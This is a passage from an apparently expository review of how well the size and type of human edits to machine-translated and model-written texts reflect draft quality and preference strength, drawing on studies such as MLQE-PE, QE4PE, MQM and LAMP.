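The systems that produced these drafts dated from 2008 to 2012, before neural networks became dominant in machine translation. Ahsan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between HTER and time for a neural system, which suggests that the link remained moderate afterwards.

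The result also depends on how time is measured. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) reanalyses the same Spanish corrections, apparently without dividing time by length. The edit rate then correlated with time at only 0.26 to 0.38, while plain Levenshtein distance reached 0.55 to 0.73. Longer sentences take more time to edit and have more to change, which raises the correlation between total time and the raw distance but not the rate. The two papers also use different correlation coefficients, which may explain some of the gap. Anyone who reports that "edit distance predicts effort" should say whether both quantities are totals or both are per word.

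### Counting a copied passage once

Devatine and Abraham wanted a distance that treats moving, copying or deleting a block of text as a small operation, as it is for someone with a mouse. Finding the exact minimum number of such operations is computationally intractable for long texts, so they use an approximation based on data compression. The compression algorithm, Lempel–Ziv 77, reads a text from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier in the text, or a single character if that character is new. With LZ as the number of pieces, the distance from draft S to corrected version T is

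d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S),

where S | T is the draft followed by a separator and the corrected version. The distance is therefore the number of extra pieces needed to write the corrected version for a reader who already has the draft.

After edit B, the Mill Lane notice consists of two pieces, the first sentence and the last, both copied whole from the draft. Edit A needs three pieces: everything up to the "3", the decimal point, and everything from the "5" onwards. Edit C needs more than 30 if the algorithm works on characters, because it has to assemble the new words from fragments such as "riv" and "ing". The separator adds one to each count. Edit B, which deletes the sentence about photographs, is now the smallest of the three, although it was the largest by word count. This ranking seems closer to the work involved, but the measure still leaves out any time spent checking the weight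 limit.

The researchers tested the distance on a language model's output by asking Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, to answer 200 accounting questions in French. Four accounting experts then each corrected all 200 answers and had a reliable reference text for each question. The researchers timed every edit from when the expert received the answer until they submitted the new version.

When the researchers compared only the draft and the corrected answer, editing time had a correlation of 0.71 with compression distance, 0.68 with Levenshtein distance and 0.42 with the word-based edit rate. When they added the reference text to the draft, so that a passage copied from it would count as one piece, the correlation rose to 0.81 for compression distance and fell to 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. The first comparison is fairer, because in the second Levenshtein distance counts all the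 unused reference text as deletions. The two measures nearly tied in the first comparison and also on the Spanish translations, where, as Devatine and Abraham point out, the editing program didn't directly support operations on blocks.

These correlations may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the experts had the correct information in front of them and didn't need to search for it. An office worker who suspects a wrong figure in a chatbot's answer may have to search for an hour before changing one digit.

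*MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, tries to account for cognitive effort in edit distance by weighting factual corrections and changes of meaning more heavily than surface changes. The weighted distance correlated more closely with editing time than the unweighted ones did. But editing time includes typing as well as thinking, so this is only indirect evidence that the weights reflect cognitive effort.

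### Differences between editors

In the Spanish data, the translator with the lowest average HTER (0.25) took 3.66 seconds per word, and another with almost the same HTER (0.27) took 2.42. Scarton and colleagues found that the times of only three of the five translators could plausibly come from the same statistical distribution. Devatine and Abraham had the same difficulty predicting all five translators' editing times with a single model. Levenshtein distance explained 29% of the variation in time and compression distance 22%, although each explained about 60% of the variation in keystrokes.

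Editing effort is also hard to compare across languages. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) had 18 professionals translate the same English passages, with three translators for each of six languages. When they corrected drafts from Google Translate, the median speed was 28.7 source words per minute in Dutch and 12.3 in Ukrainian. Translators into Dutch and Italian accepted about a quarter of Google's sentences unchanged, while translators into Ukrainian and Vietnamese accepted only about 3%. Some of this reflects the quality of the drafts, but with three translators per language, it is hard to separate the effect of the language from differences between individuals. Four of the 18 also felt that post-editing was slower than translating from scratch, although the logs showed that it was faster for all of them. The researchers suspect that a few especially bad sentences shaped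 these impressions.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a later study, gave translators the same drafts in different interfaces. It recruited 42 professionals, 24 of whom did the main editing, in English–Italian and English–Dutch. Some saw the machine translation as plain text, and others saw it with possible errors highlighted. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included the identity of the translator and of the passage, and 41% when it did not. Whether a translator left a passage unedited also depended heavily on the translator.

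The highlights changed how much people edited. In Italian, translators changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. In Dutch, they changed about 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. There were only three translators for each combination of language and interface, so individual habits may account for some of this. Still, the drafts were the same throughout, and it seems unlikely that highlighting made the Italian translators' preferences two or three times as strong.

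Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how people with different expertise edited machine translations. Three commercial systems translated abstracts of language technology papers from English into French. Sixteen experts in language technology, whom the researchers encouraged to work on their own papers, edited 95 of the translations. Four people from the translation field, including teachers and students, edited 242. HTER was more than 10 points higher for the language technology experts, on a scale where 100 means as many edits as there are words.

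This was probably not because the experts had worse drafts, since an automatic quality measure scored theirs slightly higher (77.8 against 76.3). Minder and colleagues suggest that translators learn to make only necessary changes, or that they lacked the subject knowledge to notice some errors. The study's error annotations support both explanations. On 24 texts that both groups had edited, experts more often replaced acceptable wording with other acceptable wording (20% of the points that annotators marked, against 11% for the translators) and left fewer errors uncorrected (14% against 30%).

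### Comparing editors with themselves

A gap this large between the two groups can reverse a comparison between systems. Both groups edited DeepL's drafts least and eTranslation's most, but the experts' HTER for DeepL (13.8) was higher than the translators' for eTranslation (10.6). Someone who pooled the logs without noting who had edited which drafts could easily conclude that eTranslation needed less work.

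A simple remedy is to divide each figure by the average for the same editor or group. The last two rows of the table do this with the figures from Minder and colleagues.

| | DeepL | Systran | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTER, language-technology experts | 13.8 | 19.7 | 24.4 |
| HTER, translators | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Experts' HTER ÷ experts' average | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Translators' HTER ÷ translators' average | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.21 |

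After the adjustment, the groups agree closely, and an edit counts as large or small relative to its editor's usual edits. Deleting the sentence about photographs is a minor change for an editor whose corrections typically run to 20 words, but a major one for an editor who typically changes four.

The adjustment also fits the argument from effort. In the model at the end of the last section, λ is the effort of each word edit, and it need not be the same for everyone. If λ is 0.1 for a quick typist and 0.4 for a slow one, deleting the twelve words implies a gain of at least 1.2 for the first and 4.8 for the second. Speed seems to be a fairly stable trait. In *QE4PE*, the translators who were fastest in a preliminary task tended to remain fastest in later ones, whichever interface they used.

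A more thorough approach is the mixed-effects model, which both of the studies by Sarti and colleagues use for editing time. It estimates a separate constant for each translator and each passage. One could add distance to such a model:

log(time) = a(editor) + b(text) + β · log(1 + distance) + error.

β describes how much longer a larger edit takes, after adjusting for the editor and the text. The logarithms keep a few very long edits from dominating the estimate.

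Either method needs a good number of edits from each person. Sarti and colleagues designed *DivEMT* with more documents rather than more translators, because a translator's typical speed is hard to estimate from a small sample. Editors must also receive drafts of similar quality. If one person gets all the bad drafts, dividing by their average hides how bad the drafts were. Rescaling also doesn't help with drafts that people leave unchanged, since a distance of zero stays zero.

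Normalisation can also remove differences that matter. The experts' edits were larger partly because they found more of the errors, and some may have cared more about abstracts with their own names on them. Dividing by the group average treats all of this as habit. That does no harm when ranking one person's edits, but it is a problem when comparing the strength of different people's preferences, because an editor who cares a lot about every text ends up with the same average as one who hardly cares.

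## Do heavily edited drafts get lower ratings?

Correction time depends on the editor as well as the draft. To find out whether edit distance reflects draft quality, researchers need a judgement of the same draft from someone who did not edit it. Machine translation has the most data for this, because researchers in that field collect both corrections and direct assessments, in which people rate a translation from 0 to 100.

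### Ratings and corrections of the same sentences

*MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) contains both ratings and corrected versions of the same neural machine translations in 11 language pairs, with most source sentences taken from Wikipedia. Three professional translators rated each translation independently. On their scale, 30 to 50 meant major mistakes, 51 to 69 meant an understandable translation with typos or grammatical errors, and anything above 90 meant a perfect one. When the ratings of a translation were more than 30 points apart, another translator replaced the most divergent rating. Translators from a second company also rated the test sentences, giving each six ratings. The researchers then rescaled each rater's scores by that rater's own average and spread to remove differences in strictness. The translators who corrected the drafts did not see any of the ratings.

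The table gives the averages for about 1,000 test sentences in each of ten pairs, and the correlation between rating and HTER over individual sentences. The correlation is negative because better drafts need less editing. Its square is the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one measure that a linear relationship with the other accounts for.

| Language pair | Average rating | Average HTER | Correlation over sentences | Shared variance |
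|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 82.61 | 0.18 | −0.42 | 18% |
| Romanian–English | 69.18 | 0.24 | −0.76 | 58% |
| English–Japanese | 67.96 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 2% |
| English–Czech | 66.94 | 0.26 | −0.41 | 17% |
| English–Chinese | 62.86 | 0.23 | −0.21 | 4% |
| Estonian–English | 60.09 | 0.29 | −0.61 | 37% |
| Pashto–English | 53.53 | 0.53 | −0.71 | 50% |
| Sinhala–English | 51.42 | 0.59 | −0.29 | 8% |
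| Khmer–English | 46.58 | 0.65 | −0.49 | 24% |
| Nepali–English | 36.51 | 0.66 | −0.54 | 29% |

Pairs with higher average edit rates generally have lower average ratings, with a correlation of −0.90. The four pairs with the lowest ratings have the four highest edit rates, in the same order. For individual sentences, the correlation is typically only about half as strong.

To see what the weaker figures mean, suppose we pick two translations at random from the same language pair. If both measures follow bell-shaped distributions, the more heavily edited translation has the lower rating about 77% of the time for Romanian–English, 64% for English–German and 54% for English–Japanese, compared with 50% by chance. The measures can disagree because one wrong word may ruin a sentence's meaning but take only a small edit to fix, while an editor may heavily rewrite a clumsy sentence whose meaning was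 already clear.

### Why the averages agree better than the sentences

Averaging over many sentences shrinks the sentence-level variation that affects only one of the two measures. Suppose that draft quality within a language pair has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that ratings and edit sizes, on the same scale, each have another 10 points of variation unrelated to the other measure. The correlation over sentences is then −100/(100 + 100), or −0.5. In an average over 1,000 sentences, the unrelated variation shrinks to about 0.3 points, which is tiny compared with the differences between language pairs, so the correlation between the averages is close to −1. The actual correlation of −0.90 is slightly weaker, perhaps because some influences affect a whole language pair at once, such as its editors' habits.

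Preference strength is a property of a single edit pair, so the sentence-level correlations are the relevant ones. An agency could safely use average HTER to tell that Nepali drafts are worse than German ones, but HTER would be a poor guide to which of two German drafts was worse.

A correlation also depends on how much the quality of the drafts varies. Most English–German translations were good, and their ratings cluster tightly. Fomicheva and colleagues had expected this and had favoured sentences unlike the system's training data, to get a better mix of good and bad translations. If two measures have a straight-line relationship with constant scatter around it, and we shrink the spread of one of them to a fraction u, a correlation of r becomes

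r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²).

If the German ratings had 40% of the spread of the Romanian–English ones (u = 0.4), a correlation of r = −0.76 would weaken to −0.42. The narrower spread alone could therefore account for the difference between the two pairs, even if editors responded to bad drafts in the same way.

Drafts from current systems need less editing. The translators in Minder and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, changed much less of the text than even the English–German editors did here. If quality also varies less among these newer drafts, edit size will be a weaker guide to an individual draft's rating.

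Average draft quality cannot explain the English–Japanese result, because the Romanian–English drafts had about the same average rating and a correlation five times as strong. Japanese and Chinese, which have the two weakest correlations, are written without spaces, so the number of word edits depends on how a program splits sentences into words. Editors also changed something in 99.8% of the Chinese translations in the training data, presumably including good ones. The Japanese edits may also have depended on more than visible errors. A model that Fomicheva and colleagues trained to predict HTER from the source and the draft reached a correlation of 0.86 for Romanian–English but only 0.10 for English–Japanese, although its training data included no English–Japanese examples.

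### Quality or work

Researchers had been arguing about HTER for some years by then, because many of them used it as the gold standard for evaluating programs that predict translation quality without a reference translation. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, objected that there was little evidence to support this use. Snover and colleagues' original experiment had used one language pair, at most two judges per translation, and editors coached to keep HTER low. It had also used one good system and one poor one, which widened the range of quality and so probably exaggerated the correlation.

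Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with 131 systems and nine language pairs, using 70 to 500 translations per pair. Crowd workers rated how well each draft expressed the meaning of a reference translation, and each draft received at least 15 ratings. The researchers excluded workers who could not reliably tell a draft from a deliberately damaged copy. Volunteers corrected the drafts and were told to make as few changes as possible, but received no coaching. The absolute correlation between HTER and the ratings ranged from 0.54 for English–German to 0.78 for German–English (29% to 61% of shared variance). Most of these correlations are stronger than the typical one in *MLQE-PE*, possibly because this study had a wider mix of systems and more ratings.

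They then showed that HTER and ratings can rank programs differently even when the two are fairly strongly correlated. They compared 17 programs from a 2013 competition to predict the quality of English–Spanish translations, where HTER and the ratings had a correlation of 0.68. CMU-ISL-noB came fifth when the programs were scored against HTER, but first, by a statistically significant margin, when they were scored against the ratings. With the same change, SHEFMIN-FS fell from second to seventh.

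Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in editing or rating. Several translations that the editor had left unchanged, and which therefore had a perfect HTER of zero, got low ratings, including two of 43%. One of these two was ungrammatical Spanish that the editor should have fixed. The other was rated too low. It translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), which is defensible, but the raters were comparing it with a reference that meant "a sincere man".

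Scarton and colleagues replied that quality depends on what the translation is for. A reader who only wants the gist needs the meaning to be right, whereas a company that will correct and publish the text needs to know how much work that will take. They objected to using ratings as the gold standard for editing effort. In their data, HTER followed editing time more closely than ratings did, although its advantage was smaller among the 500 drafts that took longest to edit than among the 500 quickest. They suggested that the amount of meaning a very bad draft conveys is a better guide to how long it will take to edit.

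*Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) found that an edit rate measured against several references agreed with ratings better than HTER did. We would expect this if one editor's personal choices add noise to HTER. Scarton and colleagues, who discuss this earlier study, doubt that closer agreement with ratings makes the measure a better guide to effort, because ratings don't measure effort. A 2024 survey, *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs*, reports that opinions still vary on whether HTER can replace human assessment.

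For measuring preference strength, Graham and colleagues' objection matters more than the reply to it. HTER's better record on editing time is a reason to use it for pricing translation jobs, but we want to know how much better one text is than another, and editing work matters only as a sign of that.

### Predicting which of two translations people prefer

All of these correlations compare translations of different sentences, which may vary in length and difficulty. A preference usually concerns two versions of the same thing. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence on such pairs in *COMET*. They trained one model to predict HTER, using 173,000 translations from information technology and the life sciences. They trained another on pairs of translations of the same source, to score the one people had rated higher above the other. They then tested both models on pairs of news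 translations rated more than 25 points apart.

For the eight language pairs with English as the source, the model trained on HTER picked the higher-rated translation 69% to 79% of the time. The model trained on ratings did better in every language pair, at 71% to 85%. So we can learn quite a lot about which translations people prefer from how much editing they needed, at least when the difference is large. The comparison between the two models is not entirely fair, because the one trained on ratings had a different design and was trained on the same kind of text and judgement as it was tested on.

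A third model was trained on customer-support translations in which annotators had marked each error as minor, major or critical. It had only 12,000 examples, but did about as well as the HTER model on most language pairs. Error severity may therefore be more useful per example than the size of the correction.

### Counting errors in medical notes

There is similar evidence from medical consultation notes, though nobody rated them. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five family doctors listened to 57 mock consultations and then corrected five notes on each, four written by models and one by the doctor who had held the consultation. They didn't know that a human had written one of the notes. For each note, they listed the incorrect statements and the omissions.

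The character-level Levenshtein distance between a draft and its corrected version had a rank correlation of 0.78 with editing time. Its correlation with the number of errors was 0.65 or 0.76, depending on how the researchers combined the corrected note with two other reference notes. This simple measure did as well as or better than measures that use language models to compare meanings.

The doctors copied the errors out of their own tracked changes, so a doctor who edits more will list more errors. The error counts also depended a good deal on personal judgement. Agreement between the doctors, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. The doctors found an average of 3.9 omissions even in the notes written by the consulting doctor. Moramarco and colleagues put this down to differences in style, as some doctors record everything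 and others only the most important facts.

Editing time correlated more strongly with the number of omissions (0.78) than with the number of incorrect statements (0.60), probably because typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one. The doctors marked errors as critical if they could lead to legal liability, but the correlations count every error equally. A strong correlation therefore suggests that longer edits fix more errors, but doesn't show whether those errors are more important.

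### How much of the user's preference the assistant knew

Ratings and error counts suit texts that can be right or wrong. For matters of taste, *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) tested the edit distance that PRELUDE minimizes.

Each of the simulated user's hidden preferences has several components, such as "brief" and "bullet points". The researchers created an assistant for every possible combination of components, from none to all, and had each one complete five tasks for a user played by GPT-4o. An assistant given more of the components should produce drafts that need less editing. They scored each assistant's description of the preference in two ways. PRELUDE's own measure marks a description as correct only if it resembles the true preference more than any other preference in the set. BERTScore is a graded measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

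The table gives the correlations over both tasks. The last row uses a language model's judgment of how clearly the text showed each component of the true preference.

| Measure of the assistant's text | Correlation with all-or-nothing measure | Correlation with graded measure |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | −0.35 | −0.44 |
| Levenshtein distance, adjusted for length | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| Fit with the preference, as judged by a model | 0.46 | 0.58 |

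Levenshtein distance was the weakest measure in both columns, with 12% and 19% of shared variance. It did better on summaries (−0.40 and −0.54) than on emails. On emails, the all-or-nothing measure gave a correlation of 0.05, which is in the wrong direction.

Edit distance only partly explains these low figures. Some components, such as "clear", hardly change what a language model writes, so an assistant that lacked them would still produce an acceptable draft. The simulated user also left satisfactory drafts alone, giving an edit distance of zero, even if they met only part of the preference. The model's judgement had an advantage too, since it concerned the same components that the researchers had varied. Distance did separate the extremes in another experiment on summaries, where it averaged 111.5 for an assistant that knew nothing of the preference and 1.35 for one that knew all of it.

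Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate their main complaint with three short texts about hot dogs. They asked GPT-4o for a summary as a haiku twice and as a single short sentence once. The two haiku are 17 edits apart, and the sentence is 16 edits from one haiku and 17 from the other. By edit distance, the haiku are no more similar to each other than to the sentence, but someone who wanted a haiku would presumably be happy with either.

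The example is stronger evidence against comparing two independent texts than against measuring corrections. A user who wanted a haiku and received one would have no reason to turn it into the other, so the edit distance would be zero. The researchers' own results support this distinction. When the simulated user wrote a new text from scratch instead of editing the draft, the correlations for Levenshtein distance weakened from −0.35 and −0.44 to −0.03 and −0.17. Graham and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation. The correlation between edit rate and ratings was between 0.04 and 0.51 with an independent reference, and higher in every language pair with a corrected version. The problem returns when an editor deletes a decent draft and writes their own version, because the distance is then large regardless of the draft's quality.

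A disadvantage of editing from a draft is that the distance to the corrected version can understate how far the draft was from what the user would have liked best. In another of their examples, an assistant wrongly guessed that the user wanted questions and answers, when the user only wanted a style for young children. The simulated user simplified the wording but kept the questions. When it wrote its own summary, it used ordinary paragraphs.

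### The rating of a draft and the gain from an edit

Preference strength is the difference in quality between two texts, but most of these studies judged only one of them. The gain from an edit is R(y′) − R(y), where R(y) is the rating of draft y and R(y′) is the rating of its corrected version. Raters in *MLQE-PE* and in the main experiment by Graham and colleagues scored only the draft, and the judgements in *PREDICT* cover only the assistant's text.

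Suppose readers rate the draft of the Mill Lane notice at 30 because it gives the wrong weight limit. Edit A changes one word and raises the rating to 85, a gain of 55. Edit C rewords the directions with nine word edits and leaves the rating at 30, a gain of 0. The draft's rating is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which edit reflects the stronger preference. The unedited Spanish sentence rated 43% is a real example of a poor draft with no gain.

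A draft's rating is a good substitute for the gain if editors always bring the text up to the same standard. If every corrected translation deserved a 95, the gain would be 95 − R(y), so the English–German correlation of −0.42 between edit size and rating would imply a correlation of 0.42 between edit size and gain. That correlation would fall to 0.38 if the ratings of corrected versions varied at random by half as much as those of the drafts, and to 0.30 if they varied by as much, which is possible where nearly all the drafts were already good.

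The corrected versions probably don't vary randomly, though. Editors who make fewer changes may leave more errors in place, as the translators did in Minder and colleagues' study. Larger edits would then produce better final texts, and edit size would be more closely related to how much the text improves than to the draft's rating. But a difficult source sentence may produce a bad draft that stays bad after a lot of editing, which would weaken the link between edit size and improvement. We can't tell from ratings of the draft which effect is larger.

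Two of the studies come closer to measuring the gain from editing. In Moramarco and colleagues' study, doctors listed the errors they had just corrected. The number of errors roughly measures what the edit achieved, although the same doctors did the editing and the counting. Graham and colleagues had crowd workers rate Russian–English drafts against corrected versions of the same drafts, which directly measures how far each draft falls short of its correction. They wanted to check whether raters were penalising good drafts for looking different from an independent reference, and found few such cases. This gives some reassurance that a draft's rating and its shortfall from the corrected text are similar when the editing is careful. However, they compared these ratings only with the earlier ones, not with the size of the edits. They also asked raters only about meaning, so an accurate but badly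 written draft would have seemed to need no correction.

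## Do factual fixes, deletions and rewordings differ in how strongly they are preferred?

The type of an edit may indicate preference strength when its size does not. For example, a correction to a wrong weight limit can be very short, but the editor probably cared about it. Some researchers have classified edits by how they affect the meaning, and others by how much harm the original wording could do.

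### Sorting by meaning and by harm

In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte divided writers' revisions into text-based changes, which add or remove information, and surface changes, which do neither. Edit C of the Mill Lane notice, which rewords the directions, is a surface change. Edit A, which corrects a dangerous mistake about the weight limit, and Edit B, which removes a harmless sentence about photographs, are both text-based. The division therefore helps find rewordings but doesn't separate factual fixes from deletions.

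Translation agencies sort by type of error instead, using standards several of which Fischer and Läubli describe. LISA has up to 123 types of error and three levels of severity (minor, major and critical). A standard from the car industry has fewer types and two levels, and ignores style. A rater adds up the errors, weighted by severity, and the translation passes if the total is below a threshold.

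The most recent of these standards, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), lets users choose their own error types and weights. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) adapted it for research. Annotators highlight every error in a translation and assign each a category and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes of translation or grammar, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral marks record purely subjective opinions. A minor error weighs 1 and a major error 5 in nearly all categories, and a sentence too garbled to analyse weighs 25. The researchers dropped the critical severity level because its definition often depends on context.

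*The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) notes that annotators assign severity independently of category. A grammar mistake can be more severe than a content mistake, so the type of an edit does not determine how much it matters.

To score the Mill Lane edits, suppose the notice is a translation whose source gives the limit as 3.5 tonnes and includes the sentence about photographs.

| Edit | What was wrong with the draft | Severity | Weight | Weight per word edited |
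|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weight limit | Wrong figure | Major | 5 | 5 |
| B: deleted sentence | Nothing, if the sentence is true | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| C: reworded directions | Slightly stiff wording at most | Minor | 1 at most | 0.11 at most |

The order by severity is A, C, B, the reverse of the order by size. Edit A would weigh 10 in a scheme with a critical level. Edit B would also remove a major error if the bridge dates from 1849 rather than 1894, so the same deletion can weigh 0 or 5 depending on a fact that neither version of the notice contains.

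The weights are a convention. *Experts, Errors, and Context* tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors before settling on 5. With a weight of 1, correcting the bridge's limit would count no more than smoothing an awkward phrase. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tested the standard weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors against some alternatives. The researchers repeatedly drew two random samples of 5,000 translations, calculated scores with each set of weights and compared the rankings. The standard weights gave the most stable rankings. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one.

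Severity also differs from preference strength because it leaves out an editor's personal taste. An editor who detests the sentence about photographs strongly prefers the shorter notice, but MQM would record this preference as a neutral mark with no weight. MQM is designed to measure harm to a typical reader, so it ranks factual fixes above matters of taste.

### The cost of each operation

An older paper, *Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?* (Snover, Madnani and colleagues, 2009), derived edit weights from human judgements instead of choosing them in advance. It extended the Translation Edit Rate, which counts every edit as 1, into TER-Plus, which gives each type of edit its own weight and also recognises synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word. A program compared machine translations with independent reference translations and adjusted the weights until the scores matched human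 judgements of the same sentences as closely as possible.

The researchers did this for three kinds of judgement: adequacy (how well a translation conveys the correct meaning), fluency (how well it reads regardless of meaning) and HTER. The table gives the resulting costs from the point of view of someone correcting the translation.

| Correction | Adequacy | Fluency | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut an extra word | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
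| Add a missing word | 1.42 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
| Replace a word with an unrelated one | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Change the form of a word | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Move a word or phrase | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.07 |

People who rated meaning hardly penalised extra words, but they penalised a missing word about eight times as heavily. They did not penalise a synonym of the reference's word. In HTER, by contrast, cutting a word and adding one carried about the same penalty, and swapping in a synonym carried half the penalty of a full replacement. Moving a phrase was penalised twice as heavily for fluency as for meaning, and most heavily in HTER.

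These costs shrink the gap between the deletion and the factual fix in the Mill Lane notice. Edit B cuts 12 words and edit A replaces one. B totals 10.1 and A 1.6 with the HTER costs, 2.2 and 1.7 with the adequacy costs, and 1.4 and 1.8 with the fluency costs, where A is higher. Edit C would still have the highest total in every column if all its new words counted in full, although TER-Plus would treat some of them as synonyms or paraphrases. The costs don't depend on which word changes, so replacing "35" with "3.5" counts the same as replacing any other word with an unrelated one.

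The costs are averages over thousands of sentences. The adequacy and fluency judgements covered 7,452 sentences from ten systems in a 2002 evaluation, while the HTER scores covered 16,267 sentences from six stronger systems in 2007. Snover and colleagues attribute some of the differences between the columns to this difference in data. The systems also predate neural translation, so current drafts contain fewer of the garbled and missing words that led to the high costs for replacements and additions.

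Still, tuning helped. On Arabic sentences not used for tuning, TER-Plus had a correlation of 0.79 with adequacy, compared with 0.61 for the plain edit rate. Some of this improvement came from recognising synonyms and paraphrases, but a measure that distinguishes between kinds of edit evidently follows people's judgements of meaning better than one that counts all edits equally.

### Professional writers edit model-written paragraphs

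The writing dataset LAMP has both categories and quality scores for the same edits. To build it, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025, *Can AI writing be salvaged?*) collected about 1,200 paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, from sources such as the *New Yorker* and the *New York Times*, and used a language model to turn each one into a writing instruction. They kept 1,057 instructions and divided them among three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote paragraphs averaging 205 words.

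To develop the edit categories, the researchers had eight people with training in creative writing edit 200 paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words. This produced about 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven categories, keeping only those that at least four writers had raised. All eight had complained about clichés, redundant exposition and awkward wording, while only four had mentioned poor sentence structure or inconsistent tenses.

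Eighteen writers then edited the 1,057 paragraphs, making 8,035 edits and assigning each to a category. They chose "other" for only ten edits. The most common categories were awkward word choice and phrasing (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary or redundant exposition (18%) and cliché (17%). Purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tenses made up the rest. The proportions were similar for all three models. Newer models may have different faults, so these 2024 figures may not apply to them.

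Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. The researchers also used BERTScore to measure how close in meaning the old and new passages were. They set a threshold after reading 100 edits, and by that threshold 70% of the edits other than deletions preserved the meaning. The scores showed no clear gap at the threshold, which suggests that Faigley and Witte's two classes are the ends of a continuum.

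After finishing a paragraph, each writer scored the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. One writer's median score for the originals was 7 and another's was 2, so Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted for each writer's average and spread. Character-level edit distance correlated with the adjusted score for the original at −0.31, which is about 10% of shared variance. This is weaker than the sentence-level correlations for most language pairs in *MLQE-PE*. The number of edits varied more visibly with the score, from an average of 10.2 for paragraphs scored 2 to 2.4 for those scored 10.

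Writers corrected word choice and replaced clichés less often in paragraphs they rated highly, but they removed redundant exposition and added specific detail about equally often whatever the rating. A replaced cliché is therefore a better sign than a deleted explanation that the writer disliked the draft.

Deleting the explanation may have improved the paragraph as much as the other edits did. If nearly all model-written paragraphs contain some redundant explanation, it lowers all their scores by a similar amount. Deletions would then show no correlation with the initial score, even if each one were a large improvement. The initial score only helps identify faults that distinguish the worst drafts from the best.

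We could calculate the gain from the final scores, but the same writer chose the edits, made them and scored the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues intended the scores partly to motivate writers by showing them their own improvements. A writer who has just made ten changes is unlikely to score the text as no better than before, and this may create a link between the amount of editing and the gain.

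A blind test avoids that problem. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit and an edit by the language model that wrote the original. Three writers judged each set, and none judged a paragraph they had edited or seen before. The judges put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. The average ranks were about 1.5 for the writer's edit, 2.0 for the model's and 2.5 for the original. Agreement among the judges was moderate, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

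Only about a fifth of the edits were deletions and none of the seven categories was factual, so these preferences mostly concern rewording. They show that skilled writers can share a preference for another skilled writer's rewording. The quality of the new wording also matters. The models' edits worked best on purple prose, which can usually be fixed by simplifying the sentence, and mostly failed to fix a lack of detail, which requires inventing something.

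### What one more edit adds

In a follow-up project, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) estimated the effect of individual edits. They trained reward models on a version of the corpus with 1,282 pairs. Some models learned only to pick the edited paragraph from each pair, some learned to predict the writers' scores, and some learned both. They tested the models on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets.

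Among the small models that did best, accuracy was 67.7% after training on pairs alone, 73.4% on scores alone and 74.3% on both. The scores record how much better the edited paragraph was, but their advantage is weak evidence that this information helps. Overall accuracy weights each dataset equally, and nearly all of the difference between pairs and scores comes from the smallest dataset, which has 144 comparisons. Accuracy there was 54% with pairs and 81% with scores. On another dataset, which compares passages by human writers, training on pairs did better.

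The researchers then checked whether a larger gap in the reward model's scores corresponded to a stronger preference. Nine professional writers ranked versions of 100 drafts. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these percentages correspond to reward gaps of 0.2 and 1.4, so each point on the model's scale is worth a little under half a unit of reward.

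Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the writers' edits one at a time to paragraphs that the model had not trained on. Each additional edit raised the median score by 0.2 points. By the conversion above, a text with one extra edit would win only about 52% of comparisons. Eight edits, the average for a paragraph, would add 1.6 points and win about 68%. A typical rewording by a professional makes a barely noticeable difference, and the preference for an edited paragraph builds up over many small changes.

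The 0.2 is a median over edits of all kinds, so a few edits may matter much more than the rest. It is also an estimate from a reward model trained only on paragraphs with none or all of their edits applied. Applying the edits one at a time is still a good way to separate the types, because it gives a score change for each edit rather than for the whole paragraph.

Professional writers' preferences may not extend to other people. One of the five datasets, LM Arena, consists of ordinary users' choices between two chatbot responses, and the best small model's accuracy on it was 51%, about the same as chance. Those responses are often long and differ in more than their prose, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that people choosing between chatbot answers care much less about clichés than novelists do.

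### Factual fixes

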